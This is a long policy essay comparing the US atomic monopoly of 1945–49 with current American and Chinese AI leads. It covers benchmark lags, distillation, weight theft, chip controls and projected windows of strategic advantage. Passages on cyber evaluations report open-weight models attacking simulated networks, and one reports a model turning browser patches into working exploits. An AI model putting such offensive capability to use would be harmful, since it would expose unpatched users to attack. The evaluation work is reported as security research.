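The length of the American window varies widely depending on which of these dates is used. The start of 1949 in the table is based on having one bomb for each of TROJAN's 70 targets. The stockpile figures don't give a month, but at a steady rate of production the stockpile would have passed 70 bombs between the autumn of 1948 and the spring of 1949.

| The American build-up ends with | The Soviets can retaliate with | Usable window |
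|---|---|---|
| A first bomb, July 1945 | A first bomb, August 1949 | 4 years and 1 month |
| One bomb per target, about the start of 1949 | A first bomb, August 1949 | About 8 months |
| One bomb per target, about the start of 1949 | A handful of deliverable bombs, end of 1951 | About 3 years |
| One bomb per target, about the start of 1949 | Bombs in quantity, 1953 | 4 to 5 years |
| A force that might win a war alone, 1952 at the earliest | Bombs in quantity or aircraft to reach America, 1953 or 1954 | 3 years at most |
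| Any number of bombs | An army that could take Western Europe, 1945 | None |

The monopoly is the least useful of these measures because it runs from the first American test to the first Soviet one, and each test used a single device that no aircraft carried. On the second definition, the United States had atomic bombs for three and a half years before it had enough to carry out its war plan.

The United States may have been able to exploit its atomic lead only after its monopoly ended. The war plan OFFTACKLE still did not expect bombs alone to win, so the country could hardly have had a decisive atomic force before 1952, when it had 841 bombs and the Soviet Union had few. The historian Marc Trachtenberg named his study of American strategy from 1949 to 1954 after the idea that nuclear superiority was "a wasting asset". He describes officials who felt too weak for a confrontation in 1950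 and grew bolder as the United States rearmed, though they knew the Soviets would catch up. Policy in Korea fits this account. Truman never seriously considered using the bomb there, but in February 1953 President Eisenhower told his advisers to consider using smaller atomic weapons. He had his own political reasons for saying this, and an armistice ended the war that July.

The choice between the last two definitions depends on how much the leading country cares about its allies. The Soviets could not hit back at American cities in 1949, but they could occupy Paris. American officials had just fought a war largely to keep one power from controlling Europe, and they feared that if the Soviet Union controlled Europe's industry, it would become strong enough to defeat the United States later. For a government with those aims, the window had closed before the first American bomb was ready, because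 of the Soviet army. A country that cared only about its own territory would have had a window of several years.

### What the monopoly bought

American diplomats hoped the bomb would make Stalin easier to deal with, but the Soviet delegation took a harder line than before at the London meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945. Stalin called his policy "tenacity and steadfastness". He feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure, so the bomb gave him a reason not to compromise.

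The monopoly also did not lead to agreement on international control. In 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control dangerous atomic work everywhere, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was in place. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, explains that the plan could not convince Moscow because it would have stopped the Soviet project early while leaving the Americans ways to avoid giving up their own weapons later. Stalin already had a crash programme by then, so he might have refused any plan that required him to stop first.

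Soviet control of Eastern Europe tightened throughout the monopoly. Soviet troops were already there in 1945, and the United States would have had to threaten war to remove them.

Stalin was more careful where his army was not in control. In August 1945 he asked for an occupation zone in Japan, and when Truman refused, Soviet commanders forbade their ships and aircraft to approach the northern island of Hokkaido. Stalin withdrew his troops from Iran in May 1946, two months late, after the Iranians took their case to the United Nations. He also dropped his demands on Turkey for control of the straits out of the Black Sea, and until 1947 he told the French and Italian communists to work within coalition governments. In each case he may have been avoiding war with a much richer country, whether or not it had atomic bombs.

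Berlin is the hardest case for the view that the monopoly restrained Stalin. On 24 June 1948, 14 months before their first atomic test, the Soviets completed a blockade of all land routes to the western half of the city. Waiting for the bomb would have been safer, but Stalin thought he couldn't, because the Americans, British and French were about to create a West German state. He feared that a revived Germany in a Western alliance would threaten the Soviet Union again.

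Stalin then limited the risks. Berlin lay deep inside the Soviet zone, so he could put pressure on the Western powers without entering their territory, and they would have to fire first to break the blockade. His forces in Germany had no orders to prepare an attack. The Soviets also left the air routes open. Trachtenberg points out that jamming the airlift's radars would have badly disrupted it without violence, yet Soviet officials kept working with Western ones at the centre that managed air traffic over Berlin. West Berliners could also still get food and coal from the Soviet zone. When the airlift succeeded, Stalin gave up the blockade in May 1949 without having prevented the creation of a West German state.

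American planners tried to use the bomb as a signal during the crisis. In July 1948 Truman sent B-29s to Europe, but they could not carry atomic bombs, and Soviet intelligence probably knew it. Stalin's restraint began before they arrived. On 30 June the Soviet leadership approved new air defences, with Moscow as the priority, probably because it feared an atomic attack if the crisis worsened.

Soviet leaders took the American bomb seriously in private. Andrei Gromyko, then a senior diplomat, recalled that the General Staff had worried about what even 10 or 15 bombs could do to the main Soviet cities. In public Stalin said that atomic bombs could frighten only people with weak nerves, partly to discourage the Americans from making threats. But historians have found little direct evidence of the bomb's role in his decisions about Berlin. His caution there is consistent with fear of the bomb,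 but also with a wish to avoid another great war three years after the last one.

The clearest American gain was confidence. Holloway thinks the bomb made the United States more willing to promise to defend Western Europe, which it did in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. Without the bomb, it would have had to back that promise with only two divisions' worth of troops in Germany, or keep a much larger army there.

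We can also judge what the monopoly had been worth by what happened after it ended. In January 1950 Stalin told the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, that he would now support an invasion of South Korea. Burr thinks the Soviet bomb emboldened Stalin. Holloway gives more weight to the communist victory in China, which left the Chinese free to help. The timing fits Holloway's explanation better. On 24 September 1949, almost four weeks after the Soviet test, the Soviet leadership instructed Kim not to attack, and by the end of January it had plutonium for only two more bombs. The bomb may still have added to Stalin's general confidence.

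### The case for preventive war

Some people thought that if the Soviet Union was certain to get the bomb, the United States should act first. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the years after Hiroshima that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy and be prepared to threaten war if it refused. He wanted a world authority strong enough to prevent all later atomic wars, and he thought threats could create one only while just one side had the bomb.

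John von Neumann, who had worked on implosion at Los Alamos, went further and favoured an early attack. He expected the Soviets to build an arsenal soon and thought war would then be inevitable. Groves had written in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy an unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before they became a threat. In 1950 General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air Force's war college, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic plants in a week if ordered to.

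Their argument has a simple structure. Suppose that a war now would cost A and a later one, with bombs on both sides, would cost B. If attacking now has a chance s of preventing the later war, and that war would otherwise happen with probability p, then attacking is the cheaper choice only if

s × p × B > A

If the later war would do ten times as much harm as an attack now, and the attack were certain to prevent it, attacking would be worthwhile whenever the chance of the later war was above 10 per cent. Von Neumann put that chance close to 100 per cent. If the attack had only a one in four chance of preventing the later war, that war would need to be at least 40 per cent likely to justify attacking. If the attack's chance of success were below one in ten, it would not be worthwhile even if the later war were otherwise certain.

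The Harmon committee's findings suggest that bombing might not have stopped the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. The Soviet government could have survived, held Western Europe and continued its atomic programme, hating the United States more than before. Anderson's plan was to attack only the atomic plants, but in mid-1949 American analysts knew too little about the Soviet reactor programme to be sure that they had found every plant.

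The calculation also treats killing millions of people in an unprovoked attack as just another drawback to be weighed, which many Americans did not accept. NSC 68, the policy review that Truman ordered after the Soviet test, rejected preventive war, arguing that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and would probably not make the Soviet leaders give in. It recommended a large military build-up instead, warning that the Soviets would be able to launch their own surprise atomic attack within four or five years. In September 1950 Truman said in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators, and the Air Force suspended Anderson the same day.

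Officials also saw little need for such a step while the monopoly lasted. Few expected the Soviets to start a war deliberately, and until September 1949 the CIA told them that a Soviet bomb was probably still years away.

The possibility of an American attack did influence people on the other side. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that some atomic spies may have wanted to create a balance of terror quickly, partly to avert a preventive war by the West. David Greenglass testified that he had expected two great powers to offset each other if both had the bomb. After the 1949 test, Stalin reportedly said that the Americans might have tried their bomb on the Soviet Union if the Soviet one had come a year or eighteen months later.

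### Was the lead decisive?

One view of the monopoly is that the United States had a decisive lead and chose not to use it. The stockpile was small because the government let production slow after the war. If the Americans had kept up the wartime effort, the argument goes, a few bombs on Moscow and the main arms factories would have been enough to make the Soviet government accept inspectors, which is a much easier task than destroying the country.

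Faster production would certainly have opened the window sooner. If the United States had made 120 bombs a year from the start of 1946, as it did between 1948 and 1949, it would have had one for each of 70 targets by August 1946 and about 440 by the time of the Soviet test. This is an upper limit, because the bombs of 1949 used scarce material more efficiently than those of 1946. The United States would also still have been short of crews, bases and long-range aircraft for some time.

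A few bombs would probably not have been enough to make the Soviet Union give in. Harmon's committee did not expect surrender even after successful attacks on 70 cities, and Stalin had not yielded to milder pressure. Inspectors would also have needed access to a vast country that hid its atomic plants in closed towns. They would probably have needed an army to protect them, and the United States had sent most of its soldiers home.

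Others think the lead was never worth much. They point out that the bombers were slow and that new jet fighters could have shot many of them down. Some also say that the United States had barely a dozen bombs in 1948, too few to seriously damage Soviet industry, but that was the 1947 count, and there were 50 in 1948. If half of TROJAN's bombs had reached their targets, and damage had fallen in proportion, Soviet industry would still have lost 15 to 20 per cent of its capacity in a month. The Soviet leaders took the bomb seriously enough to spend heavily on air defence.

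The United States did not have a decisive strategic advantage between 1945 and 1949 by Bostrom's standard of complete world domination. Its planners did not believe their bombs could win a war with even one rival. The lead was more useful for defending what the United States already held than for making the Soviet Union give anything up.

It is harder to say whether a more determined government could have made the lead decisive. Such a government would have needed mass production of bombs, a trained bomber force, an army large enough to hold Western Europe and a public willing to start another war. It would have had to start all of this in 1945 or 1946 to finish before the Soviet test. Groves was then telling senators that the monopoly would probably last twenty years, so officials who believed him had no reason to hurry.

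## How large AI leads are today and how they are lost

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 49 months after the Trinity test. Estimates published in 2026 put the American lead in AI at anywhere from a couple of weeks to a year, and most of the carefully tested ones fall between four and eight months. Some of this spread is real uncertainty, but much of it comes from people measuring different things.

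### Three ways to measure a lead

The usual method compares the dates on which two developers reached the same level. Evaluators give each model the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. They then look back for the time when the leader's best model was no better than the follower's best model is now:

lag = today − last date when the leader was no better than the follower is now

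The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Planners usually want to know the forward-looking gap, but estimating it requires forecasting the follower's compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models), talent and much else. The two gaps are equal if the follower takes as long as the leader did to make the same progress. This was roughly true of the Soviets, whose first reactor and first bomb each came about four years after the American ones. In AI, a follower may repeat last year's steps quickly and then get stuck on a newer one.

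Leads can also be measured in compute. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Compute helps explain how fast a developer can progress, but it is a poor guide to how capable its models are. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the American company xAI used about 86 times as much compute to train Grok 4 as the Chinese company Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. The two models scored about the same on Epoch's general index, although Kimi K2.5 came out six months later.

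The third comparison is between the best model inside one company and the best model inside another. It matters most for a strategic lead, because a company can use a model for its own work long before it sells access. Outsiders can't test such a model, so they have to adjust the public figure:

lead inside the companies = measured lag + time the leader holds models back − time the follower holds models back

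If the measured lag is four months, and the leader holds its models back for three months before release and the follower for two weeks, then the real lead is six and a half months. These holding times are only illustrative, but followers do hold models back. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would delay the public release of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to strengthen safety controls. Nobody outside a company can be sure how long it has had a model, or whether it has a better one that it will never release. The equivalent delay in 1945, from the Trinity test to the bombing of Hiroshima, was only three weeks.

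### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The leading American models are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developer's service. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Its researchers combined the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model. For each day, they took the highest-scoring open model and found the latest date when the best closed model was not significantly better than it. An earlier study using the same method found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

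This test favours the follower, because it recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the results and counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of them. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 on its release on 20 April 2026. That was higher than any closed model had scored before Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which reached 153.5 in November 2025, so by the stricter test Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on release.

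The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At that pace, a follower would need about eight months to reach the leader's current score, twice the headline figure.

Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Private tests may overstate the gap, because some testers run Chinese models through outside companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies may serve a worse version of the model.

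### Hacking ability

Governments have looked most closely at the lag in cyber capabilities, because the public release of a model that is good at hacking can't be undone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. The paper puts two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the leading closed models. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

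The institute's testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from work for a technical beginner to work for an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released five months before it. The testers also asked the models to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which they thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then.

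The longer test is closer to a real attack, but AISI treats it as weaker evidence because it used fewer simulated networks than there were short tasks. It's also hard to tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks a hacking skill or because it is bad at sticking to a long plan. The networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show that any of these models could do the same against a well-guarded company.

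The four-month figure also describes only the past. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had matched models from February, before those jumps, and AISI warned that this does not predict when open models will repeat them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart in the American government, has since given an idea of the gap in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, Mythos Preview earned 57 per cent of the available points and GLM-5.2 earned 21 per cent.

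Later results fit a lag of more than four months. The two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was released in July 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that on 16 October, the institute that measured the four-month general lag put GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model at hacking, six to seven months behind. The April jumps may have widened the lag since AISI's test, but the two groups used different tasks, so the figures can't establish a trend.

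A lag in months is also a poor guide to how much harm the follower's model can do. According to the same page, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A company with unpatched browsers is exposed to such attacks even if a better hacking model exists in California.

### American and Chinese developers

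Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's index has been American. Up to December 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average by Epoch's count, with a range of four to 14 months. The 14-month lag was behind GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. For this comparison, Epoch treated two models as equal if their scores were within one point. That test is stricter than the one that gave open models a three-month lag over nearly the same years, which explains some of the difference between the two averages, though the comparisons also covered different sets of models.

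The US government's figure is similar. In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Its testers chose their benchmarks before seeing any results and included two that the developer could not have trained on. They then used a method from school testing, which gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty on the same scale:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

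GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points. A 400-point advantage multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

According to DeepSeek's own results, its model matched American models that were only two months old. The model scored close to GPT-5.5 on a public test of science questions, with 90 per cent against 96, but far lower on CAISI's private software test, with 44 per cent against 78. An analyst who had read only DeepSeek's report would have put the American lead at two months, whereas CAISI estimated eight.

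Two months later CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in December 2025. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months old, so CAISI and AISI agree on four months as the best figure for GLM-5.2's lag.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is the main evidence for a much smaller lead. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which only two recent American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked higher. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that China had caught up and that the old estimate of a six-to-eight-month lead no longer held. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts the release with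 Dario Amodei's statement ten weeks earlier that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

But Amodei was talking about hacking, while the Artificial Analysis ranking covers general ability. The British and American test of Kimi K3 and the October estimate for GLM-5.3 are consistent with what he said. Conant's estimates were easy to confuse in the same way, because he gave one for a first bomb and another for a stockpile. Fedasiuk may still be right about everyday uses such as writing software, where a small difference in ability matters less. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025, but that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

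| Measured by | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months |
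| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The best single estimate of the lead in general ability is probably six to eight months, because tests that developers can't prepare for give figures in that range. Kimi K3 may have shortened the lead. All these figures compare released models, so the lead could be longer if unreleased models were included.

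### Published research and open weights

A leader's product can show rivals that a method works even when the leader publishes no details, as o1 did for reasoning models and Hiroshima did for the atomic bomb. OpenAI released o1 in 2024. It was the first reasoning model, a type that works through a problem at length before it answers. Several other developers followed within months, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI did, although the figure for o1 is largely a guess.

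Even a follower that can copy a leader's method perfectly needs time to train its own model. If a training run took three months and the follower understood the method on the day the leader released its model, the follower would still be at least three months behind, and the leader would have used those months to go further. In practice, a follower also has to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could copy what worked elsewhere.

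Open publication also helps the leader. DeepSeek has published several methods for saving compute, and American companies are free to use them. Researchers also move in both directions between rich and poor laboratories. The Smyth Report was different because the United States had little to learn from its Soviet readers.

Open weights help newcomers most, since they can start from a finished model and adapt it. How long companies will keep releasing them depends on business decisions that are hard to predict. After R1, the Chinese company Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models. Meta, which had argued for open models in 2024, has since moved towards closed ones, and Alibaba has recently shown signs of doing the same. If the best Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, the measured lag of open models would grow without China falling any further behind.

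### Distillation

In distillation, a follower sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The follower needs only ordinary customer access, through one account or many. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its model Claude.

The accusation comes from a competitor with an interest in explaining its rivals' success, so it needs independent support. Epoch AI looked at how much a follower could gain. About 4 billion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) of R1's output were enough to pass much of its ability on to smaller models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output scored 94 per cent on a mathematics test, against R1's 97, and 62 per cent on hard science questions, against R1's 72. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored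 only 34 per cent on the science questions.

From this and other examples, Epoch's author guesses that distillation could save a follower several times the compute, but probably not ten times. The effect on the gap is then

remaining compute gap = compute gap ÷ saving from distillation

If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and can match the leader with a quarter as much, it still needs two and a half times the compute it has. The author calls the evidence patchy, and some of the largest gains are on single benchmarks, which may make a distilled model look better than it is.

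Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, an article in an AI newsletter, argues that distillation contributed at most a little to Kimi K3. It credits Moonshot with doing known things well on a larger scale, including data, algorithms and training environments. Kimi K3 is too good for distillation to be the whole explanation. Developers generally train reasoning ability by letting a model learn from its own trial and error, and a follower has to build the systems for that itself. The Decoder's headline suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking. This is plausible, because a developer that blocks dangerous answers also keeps them out of a rival's training data, but the weakness could equally result from what Moonshot chose to train for.

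The two accounts can both be partly true, because a company can copy a rival's answers and still do most of the work itself, as Khariton's designers did with the American bomb. The dispute matters because the remedies differ. A leader can slow distillation by watching for customers who ask millions of systematic questions, or by keeping its best model for a few trusted users, but these measures wouldn't do much against a rival that is simply good at building models.

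Distillation also works only on models that a follower can access. A leader could prevent distillation of its strongest model by keeping the model entirely to itself, but it would lose the income from selling it.

### Theft of secrets and weights

A thief can take either the knowledge of how to build a model or the finished model. Soviet spies took the knowledge of how to build the bomb. In AI, much of this kind of knowledge spreads without any crime, when researchers change jobs or talk to friends at other companies.

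The Soviet Union had the American bomb design from Klaus Fuchs for 46 months before it could test a bomb, because it first had to make plutonium. A country that stole an AI model's weights would need only enough compute to run the model.

Open-weight models show how little work it takes to run a model once you have its weights. CAISI's testers downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran them on their own cloud servers. To check their setup, they repeated two of Z.ai's tests and got the same results. Their full assessment is dated 8 July, 22 days after the model came out. A thief would have a harder time without the developer's recommended settings, and might have to write some software to run the model. But that is weeks or months of work for good engineers, compared with the years it takes to build a reactor and a chemical plant.

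The weights are also easier to carry than Groves's 230 tons of drawings. Kimi K3's weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers, called parameters. Stored at one byte each, the format CAISI used for GLM-5.2, they would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a single hard drive.

Fuchs was valuable as a spy because he understood the whole project and could explain it. Someone who copies a model's weights does not need to understand them, so a technician who maintains the servers could do as much damage as a senior scientist.

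A company can't keep its weights offline, because the servers that answer customers have to hold them. It can reduce the number of machines and people with access to a complete copy, and it can limit how fast data leaves those machines. A tight limit need not affect customers, because ordinary answers are short pieces of text. Copying out all 2.8 terabytes of weights would take under eight hours at 100 megabytes a second but 32 days at one megabyte a second, which would give the company much more time to notice the theft. A speed limit would not stop an employee with physical access to the drives. Limiting who has such access would probably help more than watching for suspicious behaviour, which caught none of the spies at Los Alamos.

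Outsiders might not hear of a successful theft from an AI company, because neither the thief nor the embarrassed company has much reason to disclose it. Historians identified the atomic spy Oscar Seborer more than 70 years after he left Los Alamos. An absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that no thefts have occurred.

The leader could keep an advantage even after its weights were stolen. A thief can run only as many copies as it has chips for, so a country short of compute would get less use from the same model. The stolen model would also fall behind newer ones. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the leading score on Epoch's index rose by about one point a month. At that pace, a thief that could not train its own successor would be eight points behind again in roughly eight months, although it could use the stolen model to produce as much training data as it liked.

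### The follower's own work

Chinese developers owe some of their gains to their own work. An Epoch article points out that a shortage of compute pushes a laboratory to take risks on unusual methods that use less of it, while a laboratory with plenty of compute may prefer a proven method because it would lose more if a training run failed.

The author still doubts that poor laboratories can out-invent rich ones. New methods need testing at large scale, which takes compute, and some of them save more compute on larger models. Rich laboratories also pay better. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the gap remains large after adjusting for the cost of living. Most of the major advances so far, including reasoning models, came from companies with a lot of compute.

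Groves also reasoned from the leader's greater resources. The newsletter's author is more careful than he was, and allows that a single breakthrough could upset the forecast. The newsletter's argument is also easier to test. If followers only copy, their models should rarely be the first to do something new, and outsiders can check that every few months.

### Chips as the bottleneck

Advanced chips are probably the scarce input for Chinese AI developers, as uranium was for the Soviet Union in 1945. The United States restricts exports of these chips to China, and Chinese factories can't yet make equally good ones in the same numbers. Epoch's newsletter forecasts that these two limits will keep the gap from narrowing much for two or three years, while American companies build data centres that each hold millions of chips. Tang Jie, whom the newsletter describes as the head of the Chinese company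 Zhipu AI, has said that the gap with the United States may be "actually widening".

It is hard to say how many months of the lag the export controls have caused. Chinese developers would probably have had less compute than American ones anyway, because they have less money to spend on it. They also get some chips from smugglers and rent others through cloud services, but the amounts are uncertain because smugglers hide their trade and cloud companies don't publish who uses their machines. Epoch has estimates of the compute used for individual models but not enough data on each developer's total. A writer at Epoch guesses that the overall gap in compute has stayed about the same, and that this is why the gap in ability has too. That is reasonable, but a steady lag could also mean that chips matter less than people think and that followers copy at a constant speed.

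American analysts put too much trust in their estimate that the Soviets were short of uranium ore, even though calcium orders from Bitterfeld suggested the Soviets had more. Analysts would repeat the mistake with chips if they started from an estimate of how many China has and explained away any AI model that seemed to need more.

Three differences make the comparison less worrying for those who trust the controls. Only a few factories in the world can make the best chips, so officials have better records of chip supply than geologists had of ore in the Urals. Developers also release their models, whereas the Soviets hid their reactors, so evidence against a shortage would appear sooner. And the Soviets needed only a fixed amount of uranium for their first bomb, while a company racing to lead in AI can always use more compute.

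But the last difference disappears if the concern is a particular capability rather than who is in first place. The compute needed for a given level of ability falls as methods improve. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less before. Prices are consistent with this trend, though they include profit as well as computing costs. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, hacking tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time cost an average of $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Chip controls might therefore keep China out of first place for years but delay its building a dangerous model by only months.

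A count of a rival's resources can also miss foreign supplies. Most Soviet uranium came from Eastern Europe, so an analyst who counted only mines inside the Soviet Union would have missed it. Someone who counts only the chips inside China could make the same error, because a Chinese company can train a model on machines rented in another country.

An analyst can avoid repeating the uranium mistake by writing down beforehand what would disprove the assumed chip shortage. One sign would be a Chinese model that clearly needed more compute to train than its developer was thought to have. Another would be a lag that fell below three months on private tests and stayed there for several releases. Kimi K3 came close to the leading models on public rankings but remained well behind on the joint hacking test, so its results are a reason to recheck the chip estimates but not yet to abandon them.

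## Estimating how long a superhuman AI lead could last

The lags measured so far are between today's AI systems. A government planning ahead also wants to know how long a lead would last once one state had AI better than any human, either in one field, such as cyber attack, or in general. Nobody has observed such a lead, so any estimate has to combine today's lags with the atomic case and assumptions.

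### Why 49 months does not carry over

A month's lead is worth more in a fast-moving field than in a slow one. One common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks a system can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that this length was doubling about every four months. At that rate,

leader's task length ÷ follower's task length = 2^(lag in months ÷ 4)

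A lag of four months is then a factor of 2, and a lag of seven months is a factor of about 3.4. A lag of 49 months, the length of the atomic monopoly, would be a factor of about 5,000, a far larger lead than any developer has today. If the follower's system could do a task that takes a person one hour, the leader's could do one that takes a person more than two years of full-time work.

The figure of 5,000 depends heavily on the doubling time. A 49-month lead would be a factor of 128 if task length doubled every seven months, and more than 80,000 if it doubled every three. The choice of measure is also arbitrary, and the same lead sounds much less dramatic on Epoch AI's index. The leading score there has recently risen by about one point a month, so a 49-month lead would be 49 points, about six times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

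Comparing how long the two atomic projects took avoids the problem of pace. From full commitment to first test, the Soviet Union needed 48 months and the United States 34, so the Soviets took 1.4 times as long. With a ratio like this, the gap is

gap = (rival's start − leader's start) + (ratio − 1) × leader's time

The Soviet Union's late start accounted for about 35 months of the gap, and its slower work accounted for the other 14. American and Chinese AI developers are already competing, so the difference in starting dates may be close to zero. If both countries committed fully on the same day, the leader needed three years, and the follower took 1.4 times as long, the follower would finish about 14 months later. If the leader needed only one year, the gap would be about five months.

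The ratio changes with the starting date and with the help the follower had:

- Gordin gives the Americans three and a half years, which lowers the ratio to 1.1.
- Ord counts six and a half years from the discovery of fission to the American bomb. The Soviets needed almost 11 years from the same discovery, a ratio of 1.6.
- Without espionage, which probably saved one to two years, the Soviet crash programme would have taken 1.8 to 2.1 times as long as the American one.
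- Britain took 69 months from its decision to its first test, or twice as long as the Americans.

The ratio of 1.4 already includes the effect of Soviet spying. Anyone who applies it to AI and then subtracts more months for theft counts the theft twice. For a follower that steals nothing, a ratio of about two is a better guess, although it rests on one uncertain estimate and one British project.

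It is also hard to say when a full commitment to AI begins. The American atomic project had a clear starting point in September 1942, but AI companies have raised their spending year after year.

### Three worked cases

Suppose the lead starts when the leader's system can outdo the best human teams at the work in question, and ends when the rival can run a system that does the same. The rival can either steal the leader's system or build its own, so

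end of lead = earlier of (theft + time to run the stolen model at scale, independent catch-up)

The leader may have something better by the time the rival gets there. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that superintelligence has no sharp threshold that gives supremacy to whoever crosses it a week early. Supremacy depends on the size of the gap. This definition therefore measures how long the rival has nothing comparable, and a smaller advantage could last longer.

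The table works through three cases, with all dates counted from the start of the lead. The last two rows subtract the build-up time.

| | Short case | Middle case | Long case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival steals the weights | After 1 month | After 9 months | Never |
| Time to run the stolen model at scale | 2 months | 3 months | |
| Rival catches up independently | After 6 months | After 10 months | After 24 months |
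| Lead ends | After 3 months | After 10 months | After 24 months |
| Usable window for a cyber campaign, with 3 months of build-up | None | 7 months | 21 months |
| Usable window for new weapons and forces, with 18 months of build-up | None | None | 6 months |

The short case assumes that the rival already has people or software inside the leading company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that security experts at the major AI companies think China has probably penetrated them already. His claim is second-hand and he named no company, but if true, it would explain how a theft could happen within a month. The six months for independent catch-up is at the low end of today's estimates for general ability.

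In the middle case, the rival's released models are seven months behind, and the leader keeps its best system unreleased for three more months. The long case uses the ratio of two. Both countries commit fully on the same day, the leader needs two years, and the follower, without stolen information, needs four.

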